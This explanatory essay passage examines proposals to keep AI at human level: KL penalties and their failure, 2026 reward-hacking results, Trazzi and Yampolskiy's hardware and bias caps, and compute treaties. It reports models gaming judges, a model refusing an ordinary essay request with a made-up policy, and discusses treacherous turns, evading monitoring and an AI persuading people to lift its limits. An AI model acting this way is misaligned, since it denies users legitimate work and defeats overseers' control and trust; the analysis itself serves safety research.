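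To keep the model close to its imitative starting point, developers can subtract a penalty from the score. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* after training and *B*(*y*) is its probability under the imitative base model, then

KL(*P*‖*B*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln[*P*(*y*) / *B*(*y*)]

The logarithm measures, in nats, how much more likely training has made an answer, and the formula averages it over the answers the trained model gives. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes everything it might do ten times as likely, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An answer that is impossible under the base model must stay impossible, because any other probability would make the divergence infinite.

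A KL limit is looser than a quantilizer's because it restricts only the average divergence from the base model. If the base model shows a behaviour once in a million answers, a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats can multiply that frequency by at most *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, which brings it to about 2%. A model with a KL limit of 10 nats could show the behaviour in about 76% of answers by staying close to the base model otherwise.

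A penalty is looser than a budget, since a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for any finite departure from the base model. With penalty weight *λ*, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's base probability by *e*<sup>score/*λ*</sup>, then rescales. If *λ* is 0.1, one extra point of score makes an answer about 22,000 times likelier relative to the others. The ideal model also still has some chance of giving any bad answer the base model could give, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out.

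If a model trained to imitate human writers would find a brilliant solution once in 22,000 attempts, further training can make it find one every time while moving it 10 nats from the original model. The penalty therefore may not hold a model to human level, because it limits how far the model moves from its usual answers, regardless of how good the new ones are.

### Why the penalty can fail even when people are trustworthy

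A further problem, identified by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that the base model only approximates the people it copies. If people never take some action, the base model may not have seen enough to rule it out, and may give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The base model would still be an excellent copy, but a system trained to take that action every time would diverge from it by only 6.9 nats, while its divergence from the people would be infinite.

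Cohen and colleagues proved that simple behaviours are especially easy to reach in this way. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every explanation of the human data that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the data, and choose a kind of event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second program that behaves like the first until that event happens, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the most reward.
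3. The data can't count against the second program, because the event has never occurred. The second program is a little longer, by Δ bits, so the imitator gives it at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first.
4. A system that waits for the event and then switches to seeking reward therefore uses at most about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues.

The size of Δ depends on how complicated the reward and the event are to describe, and only indirectly on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data uses up the simplest new events, but too slowly to help much. No real model is an ideal imitator, which would need unlimited computation. Cohen and colleagues argue that better training is still unlikely to cure this fault if even the most careful possible reasoner has it.

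Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and a system trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, earning more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation, measured against Mixtral. This is stricter than the usual penalty, which they had tried first. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing.

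The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. These counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used most of the allowed divergence. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost none. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so a developer should limit the total divergence over a whole conversation rather than the average per word.

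A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. The result supports the claim that training can lead a model to a simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test the claim that the best way to earn reward is usually simple. Nor does it show a model becoming dangerously better than people, since a silent teacher is worse than a human one.

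Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model, any system that stays within the KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the real person. In theory the requests for help become rare, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator.

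### Evidence from recent training runs

Training runs in 2026 suggest that a KL penalty helps when the score is unreliable but does not reliably prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The clearest comparison is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems and scored their answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

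| Scoring and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and lost almost all its accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add stray brackets and formatting tags to fool the judge. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization did even better. It steers training away from narrow peaks, where a slight change in the model would sharply lower its score, because high scores there are often scoring errors.

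The penalty did little to limit ability. With the fixed rule, it lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points and the larger model's by almost nothing. Both models still improved greatly, though some of the smaller one's rise from 3% probably came from learning the required answer format.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to satisfy one judge and checked its answers with a much stronger one. They found similar reward hacking with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. By contrast, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking. Both can be true if a penalty matters only when it is large compared with the reward for cheating. That would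 fit the trouble Cohen and colleagues had tuning their penalty.

When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, this time with no penalty, the Llama model learned a stranger strategy. Asked for an essay on habits for success, it refused, cited a made-up policy against writing essays, and added a note praising the refusal. The stronger judge scored such answers highly. Few people would answer this way, though the model had started as an ordinary assistant.

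Keeping answers plausible under the original model can still protect their quality. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a model earned a bonus only for answers whose likelihood under a reference model fell within a set band. The model followed instructions better and its answers improved. Without the band's lower edge, the score for following instructions rose from 22 to 43, but quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to look for bad habits during training and write a penalty for each. This allowed longer training before quality declined, but the method targets known faults and doesn't measure against human ability.

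Developers also have a reason to weaken the penalty, since it slows training. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based scores, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. A reference reset keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base model with the latest trained version. In one summarization test, resets raised a small model's success rate from 62% to 78%. In theory, though, training with *i* resets leads to the same ideal model as a single penalty 1/*i* times as strong, so with enough resets the original copy of human behaviour has hardly any influence.

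## Setting human-level limits on an AGI's memory, speed and reasoning

Imitating people doesn't reliably hold a system to human level, so a designer might limit the machine itself. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 2018 design would limit an AGI to the memory, speed and calculating power of a person, and give it some of a person's habitual errors of judgement. It is meant to prevent a superintelligence, an intellect far better than people at almost everything.

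The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One does what a person can do, but much faster. Another is a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any existing group. The third, quality superintelligence, is about as fast as a person but much smarter. Trazzi and Yampolskiy designed their hardware limits to restrict speed, and conceded that a machine with human-level hardware could still be superintelligent in quality. They left that problem to software limits.

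### The specification

| Part of the system | Proposed limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | About 10 Mb is practical; over 10 Gb is unsafe | A larger store could hold all of Wikipedia |
| Working memory | Two or three 64-bit pointers to items in storage | People can keep only about seven items in mind |
| Memory access | Slower retrieval than a person's (no figure) | Computers read their memory very fast |
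| Processing | Added delays, such as 100 milliseconds for a complex image | People take longer over complex images and choices |
| Clock speed | No figure | The brain has no central clock to copy |
| Operations per second | No more than a person's, estimated at up to 10<sup>17</sup> | A faster machine could outpace people |
| Self-modification | A built-in ban, or encrypted source code | The system could otherwise remove its own limits |
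| Reasoning | Fourteen human biases | Biases could make it less capable and less inclined to do harm |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered limiting an AGI's clock speed to about 10 hertz, close to the frequency of brain waves. They rejected the idea because the brain does far more in parallel than an ordinary processor, so a computer that slow might never show general intelligence in real time. They suggested that researchers either measure how often the brain refreshes its processes or build the AGI on more brain-like hardware.

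The specification was written for an AGI made of neural networks that emulate the parts of the brain and communicate as those parts do. A human limit has an obvious counterpart in such a machine. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) calls the approach "substrate-dependent" because designers tune the artificial hardware to match the human brain. Today's language models are also neural networks, but they don't emulate separate parts of a brain, so anyone applying the specification to them has to check each number again.

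### Bits, bytes and the price of a brain

Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimated how much a brain can store by counting one bit for each synapse, the connection through which one neuron signals to another. With 100 billion neurons and about 5,000 synapses per neuron, the total is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, and they set an upper limit of 10<sup>15</sup> bits. They calculated that this much storage would cost about $50,000 at the 2017 hard-drive price of $0.05 per gigabyte.

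The correct figure is $6,250. A byte is eight bits, so 10<sup>15</sup> bits make 125,000 gigabytes, and each gigabyte costs $0.05. The higher figure comes from treating the price per gigabyte as a price per gigabit.

That slip is harmless by itself, but the same confusion makes the cap ambiguous. The paper equates 10<sup>7</sup> bits with 10 Mb, which is right only if "Mb" means megabits, yet it uses "Gb" for hard drives priced by the gigabyte. Its 10 Gb limit could therefore mean 10 gigabits or 10 gigabytes, which is eight times as much.

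Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Turing to support the lower figure, saying that 10<sup>7</sup> bits would be enough to pass his test. But in the passage they quote, Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. He mentioned 10<sup>7</sup> only as a capacity that engineers could already have built in 1950. The specification's practical target is thus a hundredth of Turing's upper estimate.

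Ten megabits (10<sup>7</sup> bits) is very little memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy foresaw the objection that a lifetime of visual memories would not fit, and replied that an AGI could shrink its images, since a picture of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to identify George W. Bush. At one byte per pixel, a picture that size takes 30,000 bits, so there would be room for only 333 of them.

The upper figure is based on the size of Wikipedia, whose compressed English text the paper gives as 12 Gb, growing by 1 Gb a year. By that estimate, Wikipedia was already too big for a 10 Gb store in 2018. Access to an encyclopedia also doesn't make people superintelligent, since smartphone owners already have it and aren't. A machine might search and combine the articles much better than a person could, but that would depend on its speed and reasoning, which a storage cap doesn't restrict.

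### What fits under the storage cap in 2026

A storage cap limits how many weights a language model can have. Developers often compress each weight to about 4 bits. At 4 bits per weight, 10 gigabytes hold 20 billion weights and 10 gigabits hold 2.5 billion.

The smaller of these sizes is roughly enough for a modest model. MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion weights, so at 4 bits each it would take up slightly more than 10 gigabits. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it 15 on version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open model with fewer than 4 billion weights, compared with 11 for the next best.

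The larger size allows much more capable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which would take up 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's small open source Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B* reports that it scored 70.1 on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, while an earlier Alibaba model with 30 billion weights scored 63.0. In its own test, Artificial Analysis measured 69% for the 9-billion-weight model and 65% for a version with 4 billion weights.

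Models can also be compressed to fewer than four bits per weight. In July 2026, the company PrismML released two compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. They use 1.71 and 1.125 bits per weight, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), and take up 5.9 and 3.9 gigabytes. The smaller version fits on a phone. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that in the company's tests on 15 benchmarks, the larger version kept 95% of the original's performance and the smaller one 90%. Scores for mathematics and coding barely fell, while those for image understanding, following instructions and using tools fell more.

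| Storage cap | Weights at 4 bits each | Weights at 1.125 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits | 2.5 million | 8.9 million |
| 10 megabytes | 20 million | 71 million |
| 10 gigabits | 2.5 billion | 8.9 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 20 billion | 71 billion |

Zhang and colleagues' chess models, which played at about the level of a club player, had 50 million weights. At 4 bits each, these weights would take up 20 times the storage listed as practical in the specification.

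Models of a given size also keep improving. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Programmer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that this was one point less than two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. Alibaba reported that it scored 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes at least 13.5 gigabytes, which is over the cap. At PrismML's 1.71 bits, it would take about 5.8 gigabytes, but the compression might reduce its performance more than it reduced its predecessor's.

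A fixed storage cap therefore becomes less restrictive every year. Ten gigabytes is already enough for systems that can write software and answer hard science questions, while a cap of 10 megabits would probably rule out general intelligence. Somewhere in between there may be a size that allows ordinary human ability and no more, but it would depend on the training method and the compression, so designers would have to retest what fits under the cap whenever either improves.

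### How much a person learns

Counting synapses gives an estimate of the most a brain could store, which may be far more than it actually stores. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, allowed 5 bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which gives 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or roughly 60 terabytes. They then made a second estimate from the rate at which information enters the brain.

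Zheng and Meister count the bits needed to specify what a person does in a task, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates in very different activities. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second, and a record holder at memorising binary digits managed 4.9.

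At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would take in about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Together they would fit into 5 gigabytes, which is half of the specification's upper limit if that limit is in gigabytes. Even at the card champion's pace, the total would be less than 8 gigabytes. If the limit is in gigabits, it would be reached after 32 years of continuous learning at 10 bits per second, and a 10-megabit store would be full after 12 days.

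This makes the 10-gigabyte figure look more sensible than its original justification does. But the estimate assumes that everything a person learns passes through the same bottleneck as deliberate memorising. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle bypass it, though they know of no convincing account of how. They also report higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At 50 bits per second, a century of learning would be about 20 gigabytes.

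The rate is also a poor measure of how good a person's decisions are. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the speed at which people select between possible actions and carry them out, and notes that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, the senses or lower-level control by the nervous system. A chess player who chooses one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, whether a beginner or a world champion. Capping an AGI's output at 10 bits per second would slow it to a typist's pace but would not stop it from choosing better words than any typist.

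### Operations per second

Estimates of how fast the brain calculates are even less certain. The 2018 paper cites the roboticist Hans Moravec for a figure of 100 MIPS (100 million instructions per second) and Bostrom for an upper limit of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, a billion times as many. Most of that gap comes from a mistake in the first figure, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy give as 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, in their 2020 sequel, *Artificial Stupidity: Data We Need to Make Machines Our Equals*. With that figure, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

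A more careful estimate appeared the same year. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusted most runs as follows:

1. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average.
2. Signals therefore cross synapses about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> times per second in total.
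3. Modelling the effect of one such signal takes somewhere between 1 and 100 floating-point operations.
4. The whole brain then needs between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, assuming that learning and other kinds of signalling don't add much.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and saw an under 10% chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Bostrom's upper limit is at the top of Carlsmith's main range. A designer who set the cap at that limit could be allowing a hundred times as much computation as a brain needs.

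A safety cap on computation must be too low for any program to outperform people, and studying the brain can't provide that number. Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computation that is enough to match a person, which he compares to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, even asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes little sense until someone specifies what the bricks have to do.

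Trazzi and Yampolskiy saw part of this problem. They warned that evolution may not have made the brain's methods efficient, so an AGI could do better with fewer operations, and concluded that designers must also specify its algorithms and structure. For example, one image-recognition network that Carlsmith discusses classifies a picture with about 10<sup>9</sup> operations. At ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, it needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and the same share of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, at least a thousand times what the network needs. This is not a fair measure of efficiency, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into categories and the network makes mistakes that people don't, but it does show how little computation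 a machine may need for one human skill.

Capping a language model's computing power at the brain's level would hardly limit its speed. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses about two operations per weight for each token. A model with 20 billion weights therefore needs 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it could produce 25,000 tokens per second if nothing else limited it. A lecturer speaking at 160 words a minute produces about 3.5 tokens per second, so the model could write some 7,000 times as fast as people talk, even under a cap meant to prevent superhuman speed.

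### Memory access, working memory and delays

Slower memory access would do more to limit such a model's speed. An ordinary language model has to read all its weights to write each token. The 2018 paper puts the speed of a computer's main memory at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 10-gigabyte model could write only about one token per second, however fast the processor. Current hardware is much faster. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that a 16.8-gigabyte model wrote about 26 tokens per second on his own computer, which implies that the computer read some 430 gigabytes per second.

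But a computer can advance many conversations each time it reads the weights, so slow memory would limit how fast the model pursues each line of thought without limiting how many it pursues. With 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a model held to one token per second in each conversation could in principle take part in thousands of them at once, which is closer to Bostrom's second form of superintelligence than to his first. The designer would also have to cap the number of parallel copies, which the specification does not do.

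The working-memory limit follows a model by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who studied how people can work out passwords in their heads. His model has a long-term memory that is quick to read but slow to write, and a very small working memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy gave the working memory room for two or three pointers, each leading to a "chunk" in long-term memory. The psychologist George Miller found that people can hold about seven items in mind, and they don't explain why they chose fewer. They also didn't limit the size of a chunk. A chess master may remember a whole position as a single item, and an AGI with three pointers might be able to reach three entire books. The slow writing to long-term memory matters more, because it stops the system from using that memory as a notepad.

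Evidence from a current model suggests that limiting such notes could have a large effect. Willison had Qwen 3.8 27B add numbers of up to 13 digits and write the answers in words. When it had to answer at once, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or 24%. When it could first reason in writing, carrying digits from column to column, it got 167 of 169 right. He used the same weights both times, so a storage cap would have applied equally to both cases. The second test was much smaller, but it covered the same range of lengths, and the gap is far too wide to be chance. To enforce such a limit, a designer would also have to block every other place where the system could write notes, including files, web pages and messages to people.

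The delays come from Hick's law, a finding that the time people take to choose grows in proportion to the uncertainty of the choice, measured in bits:

time = *a* + *b* × *H*

Here *a* is a fixed reaction time, and *H* is log<sub>2</sub> *n* when there are *n* equally likely options. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for experiments of this kind, so *b* is about 0.2 seconds per bit. Choosing among 8 options would then add 0.6 seconds, and choosing among a million would add 4 seconds.

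However, the number of options is a poor guide to difficulty. Nobody could work out by hand in a lifetime whether a 200-digit number is prime, but the answer is yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit and the rule would delay it by a fifth of a second. The rule imitates people's reactions to lights and buttons, and a system that obeyed it could still solve problems at a superhuman rate. If the system goes on calculating during the delay, the delay limits only its output, like the timer that held back GPT-4o's finished replies in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

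### Building in human biases

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggested giving the AGI fourteen cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement.

| Bias | What it does to people | Hoped-for effect on an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | They underestimate how long a task will take | It cannot plan a successful takeover |
| Bandwagon effect | They adopt the beliefs of those around them | It acquires its group's human values |
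| Confirmation bias | They favour evidence for what they already believe | It goes on believing that it should help people |
| Conservatism | They revise their beliefs too little | It keeps its original values |
| Courtesy bias | They avoid opinions that might offend | It avoids aggressive behaviour |
| Functional fixedness | They see only the usual use of an object | It does not turn objects into weapons |
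| Information bias | They seek information even when it cannot help | It thinks more and makes fewer errors |
| Mere-exposure effect | They like what is familiar | It is well disposed towards people |
| Omission bias | They judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful inaction | It avoids bad actions |
| Status quo bias | They prefer things to stay as they are | It is content to do nothing |
| Authority bias | They give too much weight to authority | It prefers conventional opinions to extreme ones |
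| System justification | They defend existing arrangements | It does not promote revolution |
| Processing difficulty effect | They remember better what took effort to understand | It prefers careful arguments to rash actions |
| Spotlight effect | They overestimate how much others notice them | It behaves the same with or without supervision |

They gave no method for installing any of these biases and no experimental evidence that one would work, and they warned that some could lead to irrational behaviour. Each hoped-for effect depends on the bias acting on the right belief at the right time.

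The planning fallacy makes people overconfident in their plans but doesn't stop them from planning. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of success, and a system values success at 10 units and counts failure as a loss of 5. A system that judged the odds correctly would expect to lose 3.5 units and would not try. One that put its chances at 50% would expect to gain 2.5 and would go ahead. The bias therefore makes attempts less competent but also more likely. That could be useful if a failed attempt does little damage and alerts the supervisors, but terrible if the failure involves a power grid. The system would also misjudge every harmless job its owners gave it, so they would have a reason to correct the bias.

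Confirmation bias preserves a system's first beliefs, whether true or false. Suppose a system is 80% sure that a new chemical process is safe, which is odds of 4:1. Two independent inspectors object, and each objection is four times as likely if the process is dangerous. Weighing this evidence correctly would move the odds to 1:1 and then to 1:4, leaving the system only 20% sure. If it counted each unwelcome objection as only a factor of two, it would still be 50% sure. The same bias would make a system with slightly wrong goals slow to accept its designers' corrections, and conservatism carries the same risk. Both biases are safe only if the system's values and beliefs were right at the start, in which case the designers would have needed less protection.

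The spotlight effect fits badly with the design's plan for monitoring. Trazzi and Yampolskiy worried about what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. They proposed logging what the system does and how much computing power each task takes, preventing it from erasing the logs, and perhaps keeping it from knowing that anyone is watching. Secret observation can show how a system behaves when it thinks it is alone, but a system with a strong spotlight effect would always think it was being watched, so observers would see only its behaviour for an audience. The system might also learn over time that nobody reacts to some of its actions. It would then stop believing it was watched in the situations where supervision was weakest.

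Their best argument for useful biases comes from error management theory, which holds that evolution favoured less harmful mistakes over more harmful ones, even when this made mistakes more frequent. People avoid someone who looks ill but isn't infectious, because a needless precaution does less harm than an infection. A designer can get the same caution without giving the system a false belief. If a missed danger is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should take precautions whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 101. Its supervisors can inspect and adjust this threshold.

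### Whether anyone can write down human limits

The 2018 paper also contains an argument that a complete list of human limits would be extremely hard to produce. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call a problem an AI-problem if all of humanity together could solve it. The Turing test is "AI-complete" in their terms, because it is an AI-problem and a judge can put any other AI-problem to the machine as a question. A problem is "AI-hard" if a solution to it would also yield, with little extra work, a solution to an AI-complete one. The argument then has three steps:

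1. A complete specification of human cognitive limits would show, for every question, whether a person could answer it in the time allowed and which answers they would be likely to give.
2. A program with this specification could pass the Turing test by looking up a likely human answer and giving it.
3. Writing the specification is therefore at least as hard as passing the Turing test.

The reasoning is sound if "complete" means all of that, although it uses terms from computational complexity for a test that has no formal definition. But a safety limit doesn't need a complete specification. A designer can stop a machine from adding six-digit numbers in a millisecond without knowing how often people forget to carry the one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy in effect accept this, since they recommend upper and lower limits while admitting that nobody knows the exact ones. Their title for the argument,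 "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", is also too strong, because the argument shows at most that a complete specification would take the combined abilities of humanity.

The same difficulty arises when testing the finished system. Caps on storage and speed don't translate into caps on ability, so a tester has to compare the system with people field by field and may overlook some fields. The tester must also decide which people to compare it with. The paper sets the ceiling at the average person but defines AI-problems by what all people can do together. A system that equalled the best human expert in every subject would not surpass people in any one subject, but no single person could match it across all of them.

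### Whether a human-level system could talk its way out

To stop the system from removing its own limits, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested building in a rule against rewriting its own code, or encrypting that code. Encryption would make tampering harder, but a computer has to decrypt a program to run it. A system that can't edit its own program may still be able to write a new one, and it could also ask a person to make the change. They replied that their AGI would have at most human intelligence, and would therefore lack the "social manipulation superpowers" needed to persuade anyone.

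This reply relies on the very limit it is meant to protect. It may have some force if the caps hold the system's powers of persuasion to human level, but it gives no protection if the caps are slightly wrong and the system is much more persuasive than its designers think. So it can't serve as a backup to the caps. The caps also don't limit persuasion directly. A few words can be enough to persuade someone, and neither slow output nor a small memory makes those words less convincing.

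An AI's abilities can also be very uneven. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time, though it was not superintelligent. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) wrote that an AI needs only to surpass people "in a few strategic domains" to be dangerous, and persuasion is an obvious candidate for one of them.

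Ordinary human persuasion may still be enough for a system to recruit a helper. Swindlers talk people out of their savings, and prisoners sometimes win over their guards. A system that speaks to many people also gets many chances. If each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a helper, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one helper after 10,000 conversations would be about 63%. Whether or not the system was human-level, a designer could reduce the risk by restricting whom it talks to and requiring several people to approve any change to its code.

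### The limitations they listed, and their call for data

Trazzi and Yampolskiy were frank about the weaknesses of the design. They listed four:

- It applies only if brain emulation with neural networks is possible and is the first approach to AGI to succeed.
- Preventing a system from improving its own hardware or software may be very difficult. It may also conflict with corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it.
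- A system under such heavy constraints may be unable to show general intelligence.
- Nobody could build a safe superintelligence by extending the design.

Language models have made the first of these more serious, because they gained a wide range of abilities by a different route. The third depends partly on the meaning of "general". Yampolskiy later argued that people are not general intelligences, since there are things no person can learn, and that an AGI limited to human fields and human capacity is only a human-level AI. By those definitions, an AGI that is never better than people is a contradiction, and the 2018 paper describes a way to build a human-level AI.

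The 2020 sequel repeats the hardware caps, including both storage figures, but leaves out the biases and the argument about persuasion. Its main purpose is to ask data scientists to build a single, standard collection of measurements of human limits, so that any AI developer could look up the relevant limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wrote that no such collection existed, and that for many tasks nobody had the measurements.

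Such a collection would help anyone who has to judge whether a system is at human level. To be useful for setting a ceiling, it would have to record the whole range of human performance, along with the time and tools each person had. Zheng and Meister's table, for example, lists the records of memory champions and speedcubers alongside ordinary speech and reading. A ceiling taken from the champions would be far too high for a system meant to match the average person.

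The data would also help people who want to make a machine pass for human rather than limit it. By the paper's own argument, all such a machine needs is a full account of what people can answer, how quickly they answer and what mistakes they make. Whoever compiles the data might therefore publish the upper limits that safety testers need and restrict access to detailed records of human mistakes.

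## Limiting the computing power used to train and run AI

The limits that Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed apply to a single machine and depend on its designer wanting them, so they don't bind a rival who builds without them. Several later proposals would instead limit the computing power that goes into any AI system, whoever builds it and however it works. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of such a rule, borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

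Most regulators would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can measure that until the system exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists practical advantages of limiting compute instead, adapted from Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025). A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips, and it rises with the cost of the project. It also tracks ability, but only roughly, because good data and algorithms can produce a better model from fewer operations.

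A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations used to train a model. A cap on the running rate limits how many operations per second the finished system may use, and therefore how fast it can work or how many copies can run at once. Some laws instead set a threshold that developers may exceed if they meet certain requirements, such as testing the model and reporting accidents.

### The proposals and the laws

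| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Running rate (FLOP per second) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | Forbidden |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | Report to a regulator |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> | None | Forbidden |
| MIRI draft, further training of older models | 10<sup>23</sup> | None | Forbidden |
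| MIRI draft agreement | 10<sup>22</sup> | None | Advance approval and monitoring |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | None | Safety and reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None | Safety and reporting duties |

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The only known way to build powerful general AI takes an enormous amount of computation, so he thinks governments can set an exact limit on it and check compliance. When he wrote, nobody had trained a system with as much as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The total he would limit covers everything that goes into a model's output, including the operations used to run it. A system working at the maximum rate he would allow would reach that total in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, about 116 days.

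These caps are far above human level. The permitted rate is 100,000 times the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a human brain. A model with a trillion weights, using two operations per weight for each token, could in principle write 50 million tokens per second at that rate, about as much as 14 million people talking at the same time. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. He relies on strict legal liability and regulation for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, with the caps as a backstop.

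Researchers at MIRI proposed much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which then cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had used about four times as much computing power. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, since many of their weights are public, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

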